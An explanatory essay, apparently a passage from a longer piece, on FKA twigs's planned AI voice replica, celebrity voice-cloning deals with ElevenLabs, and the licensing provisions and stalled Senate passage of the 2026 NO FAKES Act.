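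Ford concluded that AI twigs "likely presents more problems than she solves", and compared the choice to a deal with the devil, in which an artist escapes the one-liners but might end up in pornography or a fake song. But an artist runs that risk with or without an authorized replica. Strangers had already made fake twigs songs without using AI twigs, and anyone can clone a singer's voice from published recordings.

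A narrower version of Ford's worry is more convincing. Before an official replica exists, fans who know that twigs doesn't speak Korean will be suspicious of a clip in which twigs speaks it fluently. Once twigs has released such clips, fluent Korean is no longer a sign of a fake, and fans have to check which account posted the clip.

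## What became of AI twigs and of authorized replicas since 2024

No evidence of a public launch of AI twigs had been found by December 2026, though there may have been one. In April 2024, twigs planned to start using the replica that year. It was supposed to explain her album *Eusexua* to fans abroad. The album came out in January 2025, but no reports have been found of the replica discussing it in French, Korean or Japanese.

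Twigs instead explained *Eusexua* in person, discussing its origins a few days before the release with Juana Summers of the radio program *All Things Considered*, in an interview that Michigan Public (2025) published. A year later, twigs was still explaining it. *As FKA Twigs Is Announced As The Next Curator Of Meltdown* (Cragg, 2026), a profile that 10 Magazine reran when the London festival chose twigs, begins with the singer trying to define the title, "not for the first time". Twigs made the word up, and people have taken it to mean a flow state, a kind of nothingness or the moment before an orgasm. In 10 Magazine USA's *FKA Twigs Is In Her Flow State*, twigs insists that it has "got nothing to do with sex". A replica that composed its own answers from old interviews could easily have told Korean fans that it was about sex.

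Twigs had plenty of promotional work that she could have delegated to the replica. *Eusexua* reached number three in the UK, according to Rolling Stone UK, and won a Grammy. A companion album, *Eusexua Afterglow*, followed in November 2025, and a tour began in March 2026. Outlets that had widely covered two sentences of testimony would probably have reported on a talking replica during this period, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a big public launch. It is much weaker evidence against a quiet one, such as unlabeled replies typed in English. Twigs may also have postponed or dropped the project.

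No later comment by twigs on the replica, or on AI in general, has turned up either. Two lines from the album campaigns describe music, though they could be mistaken for comments on AI. Live Nation's *FKA Twigs Announces The Body High Tour* quotes a review saying that twigs wanted to "transcend human form", and Metacast's *FKA twigs*, a listing for a 2026 podcast interview, gives identity and bodily autonomy as themes of her new album.

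### Replicas that reached the public

In November 2025, the American actor Matthew McConaughey announced a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter, *Lyrics of Livin'*, in a clone of his voice made by the AI audio company ElevenLabs. This is the closest public match to twigs's language plan. heise online's *Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine license their voices for AI company* notes that McConaughey doesn't speak Spanish. He therefore depends on other people to check the result, as twigs would have in Korean.

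McConaughey's consent was narrow, at least as he and the company described it. The newsletter is written in English and then translated, and the speech model reads out the translation. The replica doesn't have to generate opinions on his behalf. This is close to the scripted use that twigs described to Senator Coons, and it shows that an artist can use such a replica without giving it a personality.

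The safeguards are harder to judge because ElevenLabs' announcement did not disclose whether McConaughey or a Spanish speaker approves each recording, whether the audio carries a label, or who pays whom. The publicity partly discloses the use of AI, but it won't reach someone who receives a clip from a friend. TheWrap's *Matthew McConaughey, Michael Caine Partner With ElevenLabs to Produce AI Replicas* reported that McConaughey had invested an undisclosed sum in ElevenLabs and had worked with the company since 2022. He stands to gain if voice cloning catches on, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence that a similar deal would suit an actor without a stake in the company.

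The British actor Michael Caine agreed to a broader use of his voice. It is in ElevenLabs's "Iconic Voice Marketplace", where, according to Quartz's *Alright, alright, alright*, brands can request celebrity voices for approved projects. McConaughey's newsletter starts with his own words, but a brand using the marketplace will usually want the voice to read the brand's script. Caine's control therefore depends on what "approved" means. If he reviews each script, he can refuse lines he dislikes, which is close to the control twigs claimed. If an agent approves whole categories of work, such as museum guides, Caine may not know what the voice says until the recording is public. Brands presumably pay for access and Caine presumably gets a share, but the terms of his deal are not public.

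Caine says the technology amplifies voices rather than replacing them, according to Rapid City Post's *Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey partner with ElevenLabs for AI voice cloning*. That is plausible for Caine, whose voice is valuable because people recognize it, but less clear for the narrator a brand might otherwise have hired. Caine's consent to the use of his own voice doesn't settle whether the deal is good for other performers.

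Grimes, the Canadian singer, tried a looser arrangement before twigs testified. In April 2023, Grimes offered on Twitter to split royalties equally with anyone who made a successful song using an AI version of Grimes's voice. Strangers could write the words and music without asking first, so Grimes agreed to the use of the voice in general without knowing what songs it would be used for. Grimes did make the payment terms public, which McConaughey and Caine have not done.

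Twigs's written statement seemed to promise a replica that would deal with fans directly. None of these replicas does that, though a Toyota promotion may come closer. ElevenLabs' *Toyota conecta con los fans a través de una experiencia* advertises an AI-powered "experience" of Brock Purdy, an American football quarterback, and reports that the average interaction lasted almost two minutes per user, long enough for several questions and answers. If the software composed the answers, Purdy can't have approved each one. The figure suggests that some fans will spend time with a replica of someone they admire, but it doesn't show whether they came away feeling closer to him, which is the effect twigs hoped for.

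### What the NO FAKES Act would allow

These deals rest on private contracts and on state law, including the right of publicity, which in many states lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. The NO FAKES Act would add federal rules. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the May 2026 version as the fourth in about three years, after a 2023 discussion draft and bills in 2024 and 2025 that Congress did not pass. On 18 June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the 2026 bill by a unanimous voice vote, as Donaldson (2026) reported for the law firm Holland & Knight.

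The committee's version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), keeps the ten-year limit on licenses from living adults and the ban on selling the right during life. Creditors can't take the right in a bankruptcy. A license must be in writing and include "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses", and a living adult must sign it personally. The text introduced in May would have accepted the signature of an "authorized representative", such as a singer's manager, but Coons and Blackburn removed that option for living adults in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*. The license rules no longer include the 2023 draft's requirement of a lawyer.

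Under the ten-year limit, the 21-year-old who signs a fifty-year license for any use of their voice would be bound only until 31. The license might even be invalid from the start, because it must describe the uses specifically and "any use" hardly does. If the company's lawyers rewrote it to cover backing vocals and promotional clips for the singer's next three albums, it would probably be valid. The singer would then be bound until 31, since the license rules include no right to withdraw early, and the company could ask for another ten years after that.

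The company may also keep using a recording of the singer's replica after the license expires, on the same terms, if the license authorized that use. Without this rule, a label might have to pull an album from sale over one cloned backing vocal. But a promotional clip from the singer's twenties could still be circulating when they are 50, if the original terms allowed it. New recordings would need a new license. The provision is less clear about a chatbot that keeps generating speech, because it covers a replica embodied in a "transmission" as well as one in a recording. Each new reply is more naturally read as a new replica, but a company could argue otherwise.

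The bill's definition of a replica also includes the word "transmission", which removes most of the doubt that the 2023 draft left about live speech. Typed replies still fall outside the definition, so the license rules would not apply to much of what twigs planned for social media. The rules also do not require anyone to tell fans that a licensed voice is artificial.

The bill sets stricter terms for children. A license involving someone under 18 requires court approval and ends after five years at most, or when the child turns 18 if that comes sooner. A parent or other authorized representative may sign for the child, which is presumably why the bill requires a court's approval. The rule on existing recordings makes no exception for children, however, so a replica that parents agreed to when their child was 12 could still be lawfully in use when that child is an adult.

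Union contracts that deal with digital replicas are exempt from all of these limits, including the ones for children. A union could bargain for better terms than the bill's, but it could also accept longer licenses or vaguer descriptions, and a member who disliked the result could not fall back on the ten-year limit.

The bill has moved further from the perpetual right that twigs wanted. The right now lasts ten years after death instead of a flat 70, and heirs can renew it five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they show that the voice or likeness is still in authorized public use. A recognizable recording on sale is enough, so the heirs of a successful singer should have little trouble renewing. The heirs of people who died at least ten years before the law passes could register within 90 days of its taking effect. Edith Piaf's heirs could do so, but their right would expire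 in 2033.

On films, the committee's version is a little closer to twigs's position than Benjamin Sheffner's compromise is, because a studio that accidentally misled its audience could lose the exemption for biographical works. A film that made clear it was a dramatization would probably keep the exemption.

### The objection on the Senate floor

The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 24 June, according to BillTrack50, so the full chamber can vote on it. On 30 September 2026, Senator Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected. He had voted for the bill in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* lists him among three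 Republicans who raised First Amendment concerns at the committee meeting.

Cruz worried that the law might catch satire, such as articles in The Onion, or AI videos like the ones President Trump shares. The bill exempts satire, parody and commentary, so a joke in The Onion should be safe. But the exemption covers only "bona fide" satire used "consistent with the public interest", and a court would have to decide whether a realistic fake video qualifies when its maker calls it a joke. A publisher might win such a case and still have to pay for the defense. Blackburn denied that the bill threatened free speech. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", after all its hearings and committee work.

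This argument is about copying someone without permission. Cruz's reported objections did not address the license rules, so those rules could well survive a compromise on satire. He told Blackburn he was happy to work with her, but that he objected "at least as of now".

Cruz's objection blocked a faster route to passage, but the bill is still pending. Senate leaders could still schedule an ordinary vote, though none had been reported by early December 2026. The House has its own version, H.R. 8915. Unless both chambers pass the same text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
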